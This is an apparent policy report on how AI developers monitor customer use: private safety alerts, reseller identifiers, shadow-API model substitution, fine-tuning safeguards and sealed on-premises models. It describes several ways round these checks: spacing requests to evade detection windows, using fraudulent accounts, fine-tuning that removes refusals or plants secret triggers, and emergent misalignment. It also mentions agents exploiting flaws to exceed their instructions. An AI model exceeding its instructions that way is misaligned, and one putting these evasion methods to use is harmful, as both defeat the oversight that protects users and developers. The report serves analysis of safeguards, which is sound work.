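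It is also unclear from Anthropic's documents whether the company keeps any of the text. Pogorelec reports, citing the company, that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. But the Anthropic documentation page that lists the new arrangement still includes a two-year exception for flagged inputs and outputs, and does not specify whether the exception covers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If it does, Anthropic could hold copies of the conversations that customers least want it to have.

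Anthropic probably learns even less when a customer uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock. Pogorelec reports that on Bedrock, and in the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards and all the data stays within its environment. AWS staff review other Fable traffic on Bedrock, but they can't read the text under the new system, so only the customer can.

### What is available, and how well it works

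Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud. Anthropic also promised support for Microsoft Foundry in September, and Pogorelec lists that support as coming soon.

OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August and planned to begin the rollout in September. By November, OpenAI listed it in its documentation as an available form of zero data retention (ZDR). Customers need approval and must meet technical requirements, including setting up storage. It is for API and enterprise customers, and OpenAI did not name any cloud platform in the announcement. AWS and Microsoft still monitor the use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock and Foundry.

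OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. Its documentation now refers to a white paper and a set-up guide, but neither is easy to find publicly.

Neither company's announcement gives the share of attacks that its software catches or the share of its alerts that are false, and Pogorelec's report on Anthropic's beta mentions no independent test. The companies that helped design Anthropic's system include every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, but Help Net Security described them as a self-selected group of large buyers. Their approval is good evidence that the system meets their confidentiality needs, but hardly evidence that it catches attackers.

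Anthropic has not disclosed how long its rolling window is. Help Net Security noted that the length affects what an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. If the window were a week, somebody who sent one suspicious request every eight days would never have two in it at once.

Customers also have to take some things on trust. Automated software cannot analyse encrypted text without decrypting it, so the privacy of either system depends on what the software does with the text and who can change the software. A later version could send the developer more than a category and a severity. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technical measures can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. One such measure is remote attestation, a cryptographic check on which software a machine is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents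 and software updates among the challenges that such designs face.

### Stolen credentials

Suppose a thief steals a hospital's API key and uses it to write malware. The requests come from a legitimate customer's account, and each may look ordinary. Comparing them with the hospital's usual traffic could reveal that something has changed.

Sending the alert to the hospital works well here because the hospital is the victim and wants the misuse to stop. It can find out whether its own staff sent the requests, which neither developer could easily do, and then cancel the key. The weak point is response time, since the thief can keep using the key until Monday if nobody checks the alerts over a weekend.

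OpenAI could step in sooner because it receives its own signal. But it could not necessarily tell from an alert marked as severe cyber misuse whether the hospital was the offender or the victim. Suspending the whole account would cut off the hospital as well as the thief.

Both systems may have trouble detecting a thief who has keys from five hospitals and makes two suspicious requests with each. The records would be in five separate stores, each under its own set of keys. Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", and OpenAI also mentions attackers who coordinate across accounts, but neither announcement says whether the software can compare records from different customers. If it can't, two requests may be too few to raise an alert at any of the hospitals, and OpenAI would then receive no signal.

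### A rogue employee

A bank can investigate its own employee much better than a developer can. The bank knows whether the person's job includes security testing, and it can interview them, check their other activity and call the police. It can also dismiss a false alarm without sending a confidential document to anyone.

The employee might work on the team that receives the alerts, or administer the storage. A careful bank would give those jobs to different people and keep audit logs that neither can alter.

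The bank may also prefer to fire the employee quietly and tell Anthropic very little. Abdullahi describes customers reporting back, but Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for a report and no penalty for a misleading one. The former employee could then open a personal account, which Anthropic would have no reason to watch. OpenAI would at least know that a serious alert had occurred at the bank, although the alert's category and severity would not identify the person.

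The same software also checks for AI agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. A customer has good reason to stop such an agent, but the cause may be a fault in the model that only the developer can correct. The developer would probably need the transcript to correct it, and under either system it gets the transcript only if the customer shares it.

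### A customer that is itself the abuser

If the customer is instead a front company for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, the alert goes to the attacker, who learns that something was detected and can change methods until the alerts stop. The attacker can also tell Anthropic that the customer's security team investigated and found nothing wrong.

The company also controls the storage and the key, so it might delete records before the software can compare them. The software could check for gaps, and the developer could refuse to serve a customer whose records were incomplete. Neither announcement describes such a check.

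Anthropic has some protection because it accepts only eligible organisations, and a long-established bank is unlikely to be a front. Anthropic's classifiers can still block individual requests. But if a hostile organisation did qualify, Anthropic would need its own record of classifier flags, or a report from a victim, to discover a pattern of misuse. It has not confirmed that it keeps such a record.

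OpenAI is in a stronger position because it receives the category and severity whether or not the customer is honest, and it can suspend the account on that basis. It can also ask for the text, although a dishonest customer would choose what to send.

If the customer refused to share anything, OpenAI could impose Safety Retention and have people read whatever its classifiers flagged from then on. But it would have to give written notice first, which would give the customer time to stop or move to another developer. OpenAI would also still lack the earlier conversations, which would remain in the customer's storage.

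## What can a developer learn about people who reach its model through a reseller?

A developer can often read what a reseller's customer asks, but it usually can't tell who the customer is, because the customer's contract is with the reseller, which also keeps the invoices and account records. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people who buy Claude from authorised resellers and to the end users of products built on Claude. To enforce the policy against one of these people, Anthropic needs some way to tell that person's requests from everybody else's.

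Many resellers are companies that build an application, such as a tutoring or writing app, on top of a model. Others run gateways, which sell access to many developers' models through a single account. OpenRouter and Vercel's AI Gateway are examples, and both publish how they pass requests on. Unofficial sellers resell access without the developer's permission, often from stolen or fraudulently opened accounts.

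### One request through a gateway

A gateway authenticates the caller, selects an account with a model provider, and forwards the request, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes. Suppose that a woman in Lyon uses a writing app, and that the app's maker buys access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through OpenRouter:

1. She signs in to the app with her email address and pays by card. The app maker also sees her internet address, which gives her rough location.
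2. The app's server sends her prompt to OpenRouter with the app maker's key. It may add a code that stands for her.
3. OpenRouter checks the key, charges the app maker and forwards the prompt under its own account.
4. OpenAI runs the model and bills OpenRouter.

| | App maker | OpenRouter | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | Yes | Yes | Yes, as OpenRouter forwards it |
| App maker's gateway account | Yes | Yes | At most a code |
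| The woman's identity | Email address | The app maker's code for her, if any | At most a code |
| Her location | Rough | Usually not | Usually not |
| Payment details | Her card | The app maker's payments | OpenRouter's payments |

The entries for location and payment follow from how OpenRouter forwards requests. OpenAI receives the connection from OpenRouter's servers, so the internet address doesn't show that the woman is in France. She may still reveal her name or city in the prompt.

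OpenRouter may not know much about the app maker either. OpenRouter's *New features* (2025) announced that customers could pay their invoices in cryptocurrency. It also announced that customers could choose to use only their own key for a particular developer. An app maker that uses its own OpenAI key has an account with OpenAI, so OpenAI can identify the app maker even though the requests pass through a gateway.

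Without such keys, a gateway's customers tend to look alike to the developer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) connected five open-source gateway programs to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none of the five gave each customer a separate key with the developer. Anthropic lets an organisation keep traffic apart in separate workspaces, but it limits each organisation to 100, so a large gateway could not give every customer its own. OpenRouter, for example, reports 10 million users. A gateway of that size has to label individual requests if the developer is to tell its customers apart.

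### End-user identifiers

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept such labels but don't require them. OpenAI's label is the safety identifier mentioned earlier, and OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* recommends using a hash of the person's username or email address. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of text, and the same text always gives the same code, but nobody can run the computation backwards. For people who have not logged in, the app can send a session ID, although a visitor who starts a new session will probably get a new one.

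Anthropic accepts a similar code, called `user_id`, which it may use to help detect abuse. It tells customers not to include names, email addresses or phone numbers in it.

If OpenAI detects too much suspicious cybersecurity activity from an organisation that sends no identifiers, it may suspend the entire organisation. If the organisation sends them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This gives resellers a good commercial reason to send identifiers. But mistakes can be hard to undo, because OpenAI may block an identifier from its models completely for high-confidence violations, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

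OpenRouter and Vercel both pass on user identifiers, but app makers have to supply them. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that the gateway mixes the app maker's identifier for each user into a hashed identity and never forwards the original. If the app maker sends no identifiers, all of its users share one identity, and a block that one of them triggers can affect the app maker's whole account.

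According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway puts the user's code into whichever field the provider uses, and sends the same code if it has to switch to another provider partway through. Vercel also attaches the code when a cloud company serves the model. For Claude on Amazon Bedrock, however, the code goes to AWS, because Anthropic can't see Bedrock's traffic.

Anthropic is also testing user profiles, which can hold much more information. A reseller registers a customer once and then attaches the profile's ID to that customer's requests. According to Anthropic's *Create User Profile*, a profile can represent an end user of an application or a company that buys Claude access from the reseller.

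| | OpenAI safety identifier | Anthropic `user_id` | Anthropic user profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it represents | An end user | An end user | An end user or a company |
| What the reseller can send | A code | A code | Name, country, hashed email address, sign-up date and other details |
| What the developer can do with it | Block one user | Look for abuse by one user | Approve one customer for restricted uses, or withdraw the approval |

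Every detail in a profile is optional, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the company does not verify what the reseller enters. The reseller can, however, create a link that sends its customer to Anthropic's verification portal, which lets Anthropic learn something about the customer without relying on the reseller. Anthropic can then grant or withdraw approval for that profile alone.

### A hypothetical example: 10,000 users behind one account

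Suppose an app has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, and a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000. The app then produces about 200 false flags a day, typically varying by about 14 either way. If one attacker sends ten requests that the classifier flags, the total rises to about 210, which is within the normal daily variation.

With identifiers, the developer can count the flags for each user. An ordinary user gets a false flag about once every 50 days. The chance that such a user gets three on the same day is about

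(20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6) × 0.001³ ≈ 0.0000011

Among 10,000 users, that would happen about once in three months. An attacker with ten flags in one day would be easy to spot.

As in the earlier example, the calculation assumes that flags are independent, and an attacker could avoid detection by spreading the requests over several accounts. It also assumes that the reseller assigns codes honestly. A dishonest reseller could give the attacker a new code for every request.

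### How to limit what the developer learns

A privacy-minded customer could object that the woman in Lyon agreed to use a writing app, and that two more companies should not get to track her. Even without her name, a stable code lets OpenAI collect everything she asks over months. A reseller might also object because developers sell directly too and could try to win over its customers.

The reseller can limit the disclosure by choosing a different kind of code. If the code is a plain hash of an email address, anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, so a developer that already has the woman's address could recognise her. The reseller can prevent this by adding a secret before computing the hash, or by using a random code instead.

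| Code | Can the developer find the email address by guessing? | Can it recognise one person at two resellers? |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | No | No |
| Hash of the email address with the reseller's secret added | No | No |
| Plain hash of the email address | Yes | Yes, if both resellers use the same method |

A code that better protects a user's identity also makes it easier for a banned attacker to start again with another reseller. For most applications, a random code or a hash made with a secret still seems the better choice. Either one lets the developer block one user of one reseller, which is the main purpose of the identifiers, and the reseller can still look up who the user is. If the developer suspects a serious crime, it can ask the reseller for the name, though whether the reseller has to answer depends on their contract and the law.

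A plain hash may not help much with repeat offenders, because a banned person can sign up with a new email address. Gateways such as OpenRouter may also prevent a match. OpenRouter includes the app maker's code in another hash, so the result probably differs from what OpenAI would receive directly from the same app.

### Identity checks and regional limits

An identity check covers whoever has the account with the developer. If a gateway has the account, the developer verifies the gateway and learns nothing about the gateway's customers.

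Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for a few uses of its models. The checks require much the same evidence as OpenAI's, including a government ID and sometimes a selfie. Persona, an outside verification company, holds the ID and selfie images. Anthropic keeps no copies, which also limits disclosure, but it can view the records when it needs to, for example for an appeal.

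Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that the policy allowing Anthropic to ask for ID, effective from 8 July 2026, did not cover business subscriptions.

In June 2026, the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it had no immediate way to verify who its users were. Gateways had to withdraw access too, and Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* announced a suspension for all users.

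Developers themselves check customers before giving them access to the models that could do the most damage. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations verified through Anthropic's own programmes. OpenAI's approvals for specialised cybersecurity models each cover a particular person or service, project and model. For GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the internet addresses from which they will send requests. A reseller therefore can't extend its own approval to its customers.

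Limits based on location or ownership are harder to enforce through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A request sent through a gateway normally arrives from the gateway's own servers, so the developer can learn little from its IP address about the customer's country and nothing about who owns the customer.

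Anthropic's user profiles would help only a little. They have a field for the country but none for the company's owner. Anthropic could look up the owner if the reseller gave the company's name, but that is optional too, and a reseller that makes its money by getting around regional limits probably wouldn't provide it.

### Stolen keys and fraudulent accounts

Unofficial sellers need accounts that the developer or its cloud host will accept. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had stolen API keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, built software to get around the service's safeguards, and sold access to others. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the software's alleged developers, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said people had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without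 their consent.

Checking the identities of paying customers would not have identified those buyers. Their requests used a real customer's key, so the account records identified the victim instead.

Anthropic described fraudulent accounts on a much larger scale in February 2026. It accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude to train their own models. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

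| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

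According to Anthropic, these companies got access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other leading models. The services spread traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's own API and on cloud platforms, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

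The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A small business could easily send that many, and Anthropic acknowledged that a typical prompt might look harmless. But thousands of variations of the same prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts stood out.

Anthropic still traced the campaigns to particular companies. It compared internet addresses, information attached to the requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic matched details from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

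The case shows that a developer can sometimes identify the people behind a reseller without the reseller's help. But Anthropic needed a great deal of traffic and records from many accounts to do so, and someone who buys ten prompts from the same proxy service would leave much less evidence. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for the identification, because it published no logs they could check, and the three companies it accused are its competitors.

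In response, Anthropic said it was building tools to detect coordinated accounts and was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which the fraudsters had exploited most often. Sharing indicators could help detect the accounts on cloud platforms, where Anthropic may not be able to read the traffic itself.

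### Do unofficial sellers supply the model they advertise?

Some requests to an unofficial seller may never reach the developer of the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could charge for one model and run another. The replacement could be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or fine-tuned version, or a different company's model. The customer sees only the answers, so a substitution is hard to prove.

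*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", defined as services that sell access through their own accounts, get around regional restrictions and do not disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter. The study found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of them, so a developer that wanted to complain might not know whom to contact.

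Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three services between September and December 2025, for a total of 24 cases. They used a fingerprinting program that sends chosen questions to a model and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In another three, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

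In four of the 11 mismatches, the closest match came from a different developer. For instance, two services claimed to sell GPT-5, but their answers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. In the other seven, the closest match was another model from the same developer. One of those seven customers asked for GPT-5-mini and apparently got the more capable GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a cheap replacement.

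The fingerprinting program was right 96% of the time when Zhang and colleagues tested it on six services of their own, where they knew which model was running. Three services are too few to estimate how common substitution is among the other 14 or in the whole market.

A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal service either. All three services appeared to run the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sellers may have cut the model's reasoning to save money.

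*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models at 20 services it calls relays. Ten charged less than the official price for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and ten charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed. They asked each question five times and compared the results with the official API's.

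| | Low-price relays | Same- or higher-price relays |
|---|---|---|
| Relays tested | 10 | 10 |
| Relays whose accuracy differed from the official model's | 7 | 2 |

The difference between the groups is suggestive but not conclusive, since chance alone would produce one at least this large about 7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found no link between a seller's price and how much accuracy its customers lost. Neither sample was random, so a high price is not good evidence that a seller is honest.

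When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 relay-model combinations, seven gained or lost a flag. They did not identify which models the relays ran, and changed instructions or settings, rather than a different model, could have lowered the scores. The test could also miss a relay that substitutes another model for only some answers. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra, the test raised a flag only 4% of the time.

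They also found signs that relays change more than the model. Given the same requests as the official API, five relays counted between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens. These relays may have added hidden text to the prompts, or only counted tokens differently. If they added text, the developer's logs would contain words the user never wrote, and a reviewer might blame the wrong person for them.

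When a seller substitutes another model, the developer of the advertised model can't screen the request, and its safeguards don't apply to the answer. A user who thinks they are asking GPT-5 for help with an attack might get that help from GLM-4-9B, and OpenAI would have no record of the request. If the seller sends only some requests to the real model, OpenAI gets an incomplete record of the user's requests, under an account that isn't the user's.

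## Do a developer's safeguards survive fine-tuning by a customer?

Some safeguards survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a customer's examples, which can weaken the refusals the developer trained into it. It does not change the classifiers and logs outside the model, which keep working as long as the host runs them.

Companies fine-tune models to make them answer in a particular style or perform better on a narrow task. Suppose an insurer wants letters to its customers in its house style. On OpenAI's hosted service, the insurer would write and upload sample requests, each with the letter it wants in reply. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with 50. OpenAI then trains the model, which takes minutes or hours, and gives the insurer a model ID to use in its requests.

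The insurer never receives the weights. Microsoft likewise gives customers of its serverless service exclusive use of their tuned models, but does not let them download the models. A customer that holds readable weights can tune them on its own machines, where no host screens the examples or tests the result.

### Which services are open in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting, and in July it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule.

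Microsoft still lets existing customers fine-tune several older OpenAI models. In May 2026 it began letting approved customers use reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training rewards the higher-scoring ones.

Google expanded its tuning service on 20 November, when tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google had ended tuning through its separate Gemini API in May 2025, when it retired the last model that supported it, according to a reply to Cristobal's forum post, *Gemini API fine-tuning disabled?*.

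Customers have fine-tuned Claude through Amazon Bedrock, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described as the only fully managed service for doing so. In July 2026, AWS still listed a Claude 3 model for fine-tuning, alongside its own Nova models. A code sample from Anthropic uses the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, but that alone does not establish that Bedrock accepts it.

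| Company | Models open to tuning | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older models, such as GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | Existing customers |
| Microsoft | GPT-5 | Approved customers |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google Cloud customers |
| AWS | Amazon Nova | AWS customers |
| Anthropic, through AWS | Claude 3 Haiku | AWS customers as of July 2026; unclear since |

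Most of these models are older or smaller than their developers' best, which limits the harm a badly tuned model could do even if it stops refusing harmful requests.

### Screening the examples

A hosted service can check a customer's examples before training starts. Microsoft documents this step in the most detail. According to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, software scans the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused it.

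OpenAI screens training files too, and some customers complain that it explains too little. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer reported that the company had rejected a file as unsafe although nothing in it broke the rules. Another complained that OpenAI could accept a dataset and then block it a month later. Outsiders cannot check either account, but false alarms are a real drawback of screening, and a host that wants fewer of them has to let more doubtful files through.

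Screening can also miss harmful training. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) points out that a dataset can look completely harmless and still teach a model dangerous behaviour. A host therefore needs to examine the fine-tuned model as well as the training examples.

### Training and testing the model

The host runs the training, so it decides which methods and settings customers may use. Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small part of the model. Google's fine-tuning produces an adapter, a relatively small set of numbers that adjusts the original model's behaviour.

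Training passes over the examples several times, and the service can save a usable version of the model after each pass. A customer might be able to avoid the final test by stopping a job early and using the unfinished model. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* says that the saved version from a paused job becomes available only after the safety evaluation, which prevents this for paused jobs.

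Microsoft tests the tuned model by simulating conversations with it and measuring how often it produces harmful content. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have adjusted the content filters they use elsewhere.

Microsoft's test uses the same four categories as its data screening. None of them covers help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a model that writes malware on request after fine-tuning might pass. The documentation covers only GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and it is unclear whether Microsoft tests fine-tuned versions of GPT-5 more broadly.

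OpenAI states that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but gives much less detail. According to its April 2026 documentation, AWS runs automated tests on tuned models and can fail a fine-tuning job if the model's answers conflict with the developer's licence terms. It may still charge the customer for the failed job. Anthropic depends on these tests because it can't access the Bedrock account that contains its model and training software.

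Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation that the customer sets up, and uses fluency as the example measure. This evaluation helps the customer judge quality, but a customer who wanted a harmful model could skip it. It is unclear whether Google also runs a compulsory safety test.

### How much tuning can weaken refusals

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Fine-tuning on a customer's examples changes those weights, so it can also change what the model refuses.

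The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat. In a 2024 summary for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the researchers reported that ten training examples were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The tuning cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware and hate speech.

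Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's answers. That may be true for an insurer that wants better letters, but Qi and colleagues' result suggests that it does not hold for safety. Capping the size of the dataset would not protect refusals, because OpenAI and Microsoft already require at least ten examples.

Qi and colleagues also found that common, benign datasets weakened safety to some extent, so an honest customer can damage a safeguard without knowing it. The Stanford HAI summary concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though the customer has no direct access to the weights.

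Fine-tuning can change more than whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't disclose them. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for the flawed code for a security class. The fine-tuned model still refused many harmful requests, so a test that only counted refusals could have missed the problem.

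These results do not give a failure rate for today's services, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are old models and hosts can add checks. But the weakness remains. Microsoft (2026) warned in February that fine-tuning on small amounts of data can shift a model's safety behaviour. It also stressed that developers' current safety training reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments.

### How reliable are the tests?

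A fine-tuned model may pass or fail a safety test partly by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes experiments on 150 saved versions of tuned models, made from two base models and two datasets. Tuning lowered safety, and the measured drop varied with details that should hardly matter, such as the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. If the same examples can produce a safer or less safe model by chance, a host can learn little from one test of one model about the next model trained on them.

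Hosts also change their tests. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a model had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier one trained on the same data with the same seed and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since issued a fix. This looks like a fault in OpenAI's system, but the customer could not tell it from a real loss of safety.

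Better detection is possible. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* tested an AI agent that rated the risk of each fine-tuning job using the training data and the models from before and after tuning. The agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones.

Suppose a host runs 10,000 tuning jobs, ten of them malicious. At those rates, the agent would catch five or six of the ten and also flag about 100 harmless jobs. Only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious, so the host should have a person review each one before punishing anybody. That would take about 106 reviews, which is manageable.

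A detection rate of 56.2% is much less useful if the attacker can keep trying. Assume that each attempt has an independent 56.2% chance of detection and that the host rejects the job but leaves the account open. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is then:

1 − 0.562³ ≈ 82%

If the host instead closed the account after confirming the first malicious job, the attacker would need a new account to try again. The identity checks that protect ordinary API access would therefore also help protect fine-tuning.

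### Classifiers and logs after deployment

When a customer uses a tuned model, prompts and outputs still pass through the host's machines. The host can run the same classifiers on them, because fine-tuning changes only the model. In its April documentation, AWS said it may run its classifiers on models that customers have tuned through Bedrock.

| Safeguard | Can the customer's examples weaken it? | What else can weaken or remove it? |
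|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Jailbreaks |
| Classifiers on prompts and outputs | No | The host turning them off or letting the customer adjust them |
| Logs | No | Zero data retention (ZDR), expiry or deletion |
| Account suspension | No | The customer opening another account |

Fine-tuning that makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests may let more harmful answers reach users, even if the developer's classifier works as well as before. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and a classifier blocks 90% of the harmful answers that remain. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers ten, and one answer reaches the user. If tuning cuts the refusal rate to 20%, the model answers 800, and the classifier, still blocking 90%, lets 80 through.

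These rates are invented, and a tuned model might also phrase its answers in ways the classifier recognises less well. A host that allows tuning should probably run stricter classifiers on the tuned models than on the originals.

Hosts do not necessarily do this. Microsoft applies default filters to the prompts and outputs of Azure OpenAI models, but customers can configure them. Customers can't adjust Microsoft's deployment test at all, so in that respect the test is stricter than the protection afterwards. OpenAI says its system for sorting requests by risk covers GPT-5 and later models. Its customers fine-tune GPT-4.1 and other older models, which came out before that system, and it is unclear what classifiers screen those models' traffic.

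A host can use logs to find misuse that its tests missed. Some malicious fine-tuning produces a model that seems harmless until the attacker uses a secret trigger. The host would be unlikely to find the trigger in a test, but it might notice the harmful outputs in its logs once the attacker began using the trigger.

Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces this chance. OpenAI lists fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for ZDR, so it stores their data until the customer deletes it. But the finished model answers through the API's ordinary endpoints, which are eligible. OpenAI could therefore have a customer's training examples but, apart from the usual exceptions, no record of what the customer later asked the model.

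### Deletion

Customers can usually delete a tuned model and its training files themselves. This protects privacy, since the training examples may contain confidential letters or medical records, but it can also remove evidence of misuse. Microsoft does not store training data as part of its safety evaluation and records only whether the model was fit to deploy. If a customer misused a tuned model and then deleted it and its training files, an investigator might have little left to examine except logs of the model's use.

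Microsoft also deletes a tuned model's deployment after 15 days without use, which reduces the number of idle models that an intruder could find. Deletion stops only the running service and does not withdraw the model, which the customer can deploy again at any time.

### What happens when the base model retires

A fine-tuned model depends on its base model because the adjustments fit only that model's weights. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, every model tuned from it stops working the same day. A customer who wants to continue has to train a newer model on the old examples, and the result needs its own safety test.

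Microsoft keeps tuned versions running for longer. In the table below, the Microsoft dates come from its June 2026 schedule, and the OpenAI dates come from the retirement schedule that OpenAI publishes for its own service:

| Base model | Microsoft retires the base model | OpenAI shuts down its tuned versions | Microsoft shuts down its tuned versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
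| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

Microsoft also lets existing customers train new versions of both models until at least April 2027. But a customer that tunes GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's own service in the first days of January will be able to use the tuned model for little more than a week.

The extension has a commercial reason. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), Microsoft's davevoutila reported that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models. Those customers would have to retrain and retest their systems if the models were withdrawn.

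Google's practice may be closer to OpenAI's. In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, Cristobal reported that a tuned Gemini model showed the same expiry date as its base model. This is one customer's account, and the reply from Google's forum staff did not settle the question.

Longer support also affects safety. If OpenAI trains a newer model to resist a jailbreak, tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on Microsoft's service do not gain that resistance. Microsoft can still update the classifiers around all of these tuned models at once, without retraining them. But each customer would have to move to the newer model to improve refusals, and fine-tuning it on the same examples might weaken them again.

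## What control remains over a sealed model on the customer's premises?

A developer can keep a customer from reading the weights of a model on the customer's premises by encrypting them and approving only machines where nothing but approved software can decrypt them. The developer's other powers depend mostly on whether the machine stays connected. The developer or its host can update or stop the model over a connection, but without one the developer may need the customer's help to do either.

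The main buyers are banks, law firms, energy companies and governments that have to keep certain data on their own premises. Many could instead download an open-weight model, over which its developer has no technical control. Сизов (2026) notes in the Ukrainian news report *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* that businesses increasingly do this, and that on-site Claude lets Anthropic into data centres that a closed model could not otherwise enter. A sealed machine gives the developer less oversight than its API would but more than open weights would, so its effect on oversight depends on which of these the customer would otherwise have used.

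### How encrypted weights run on hardware the developer does not own

Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored on a disk or sent across a network. But a model can't run on encrypted weights, so the machine has to decrypt them first, and the machine's owner could then normally copy them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data and weights unreadable to the owner while they are in use.

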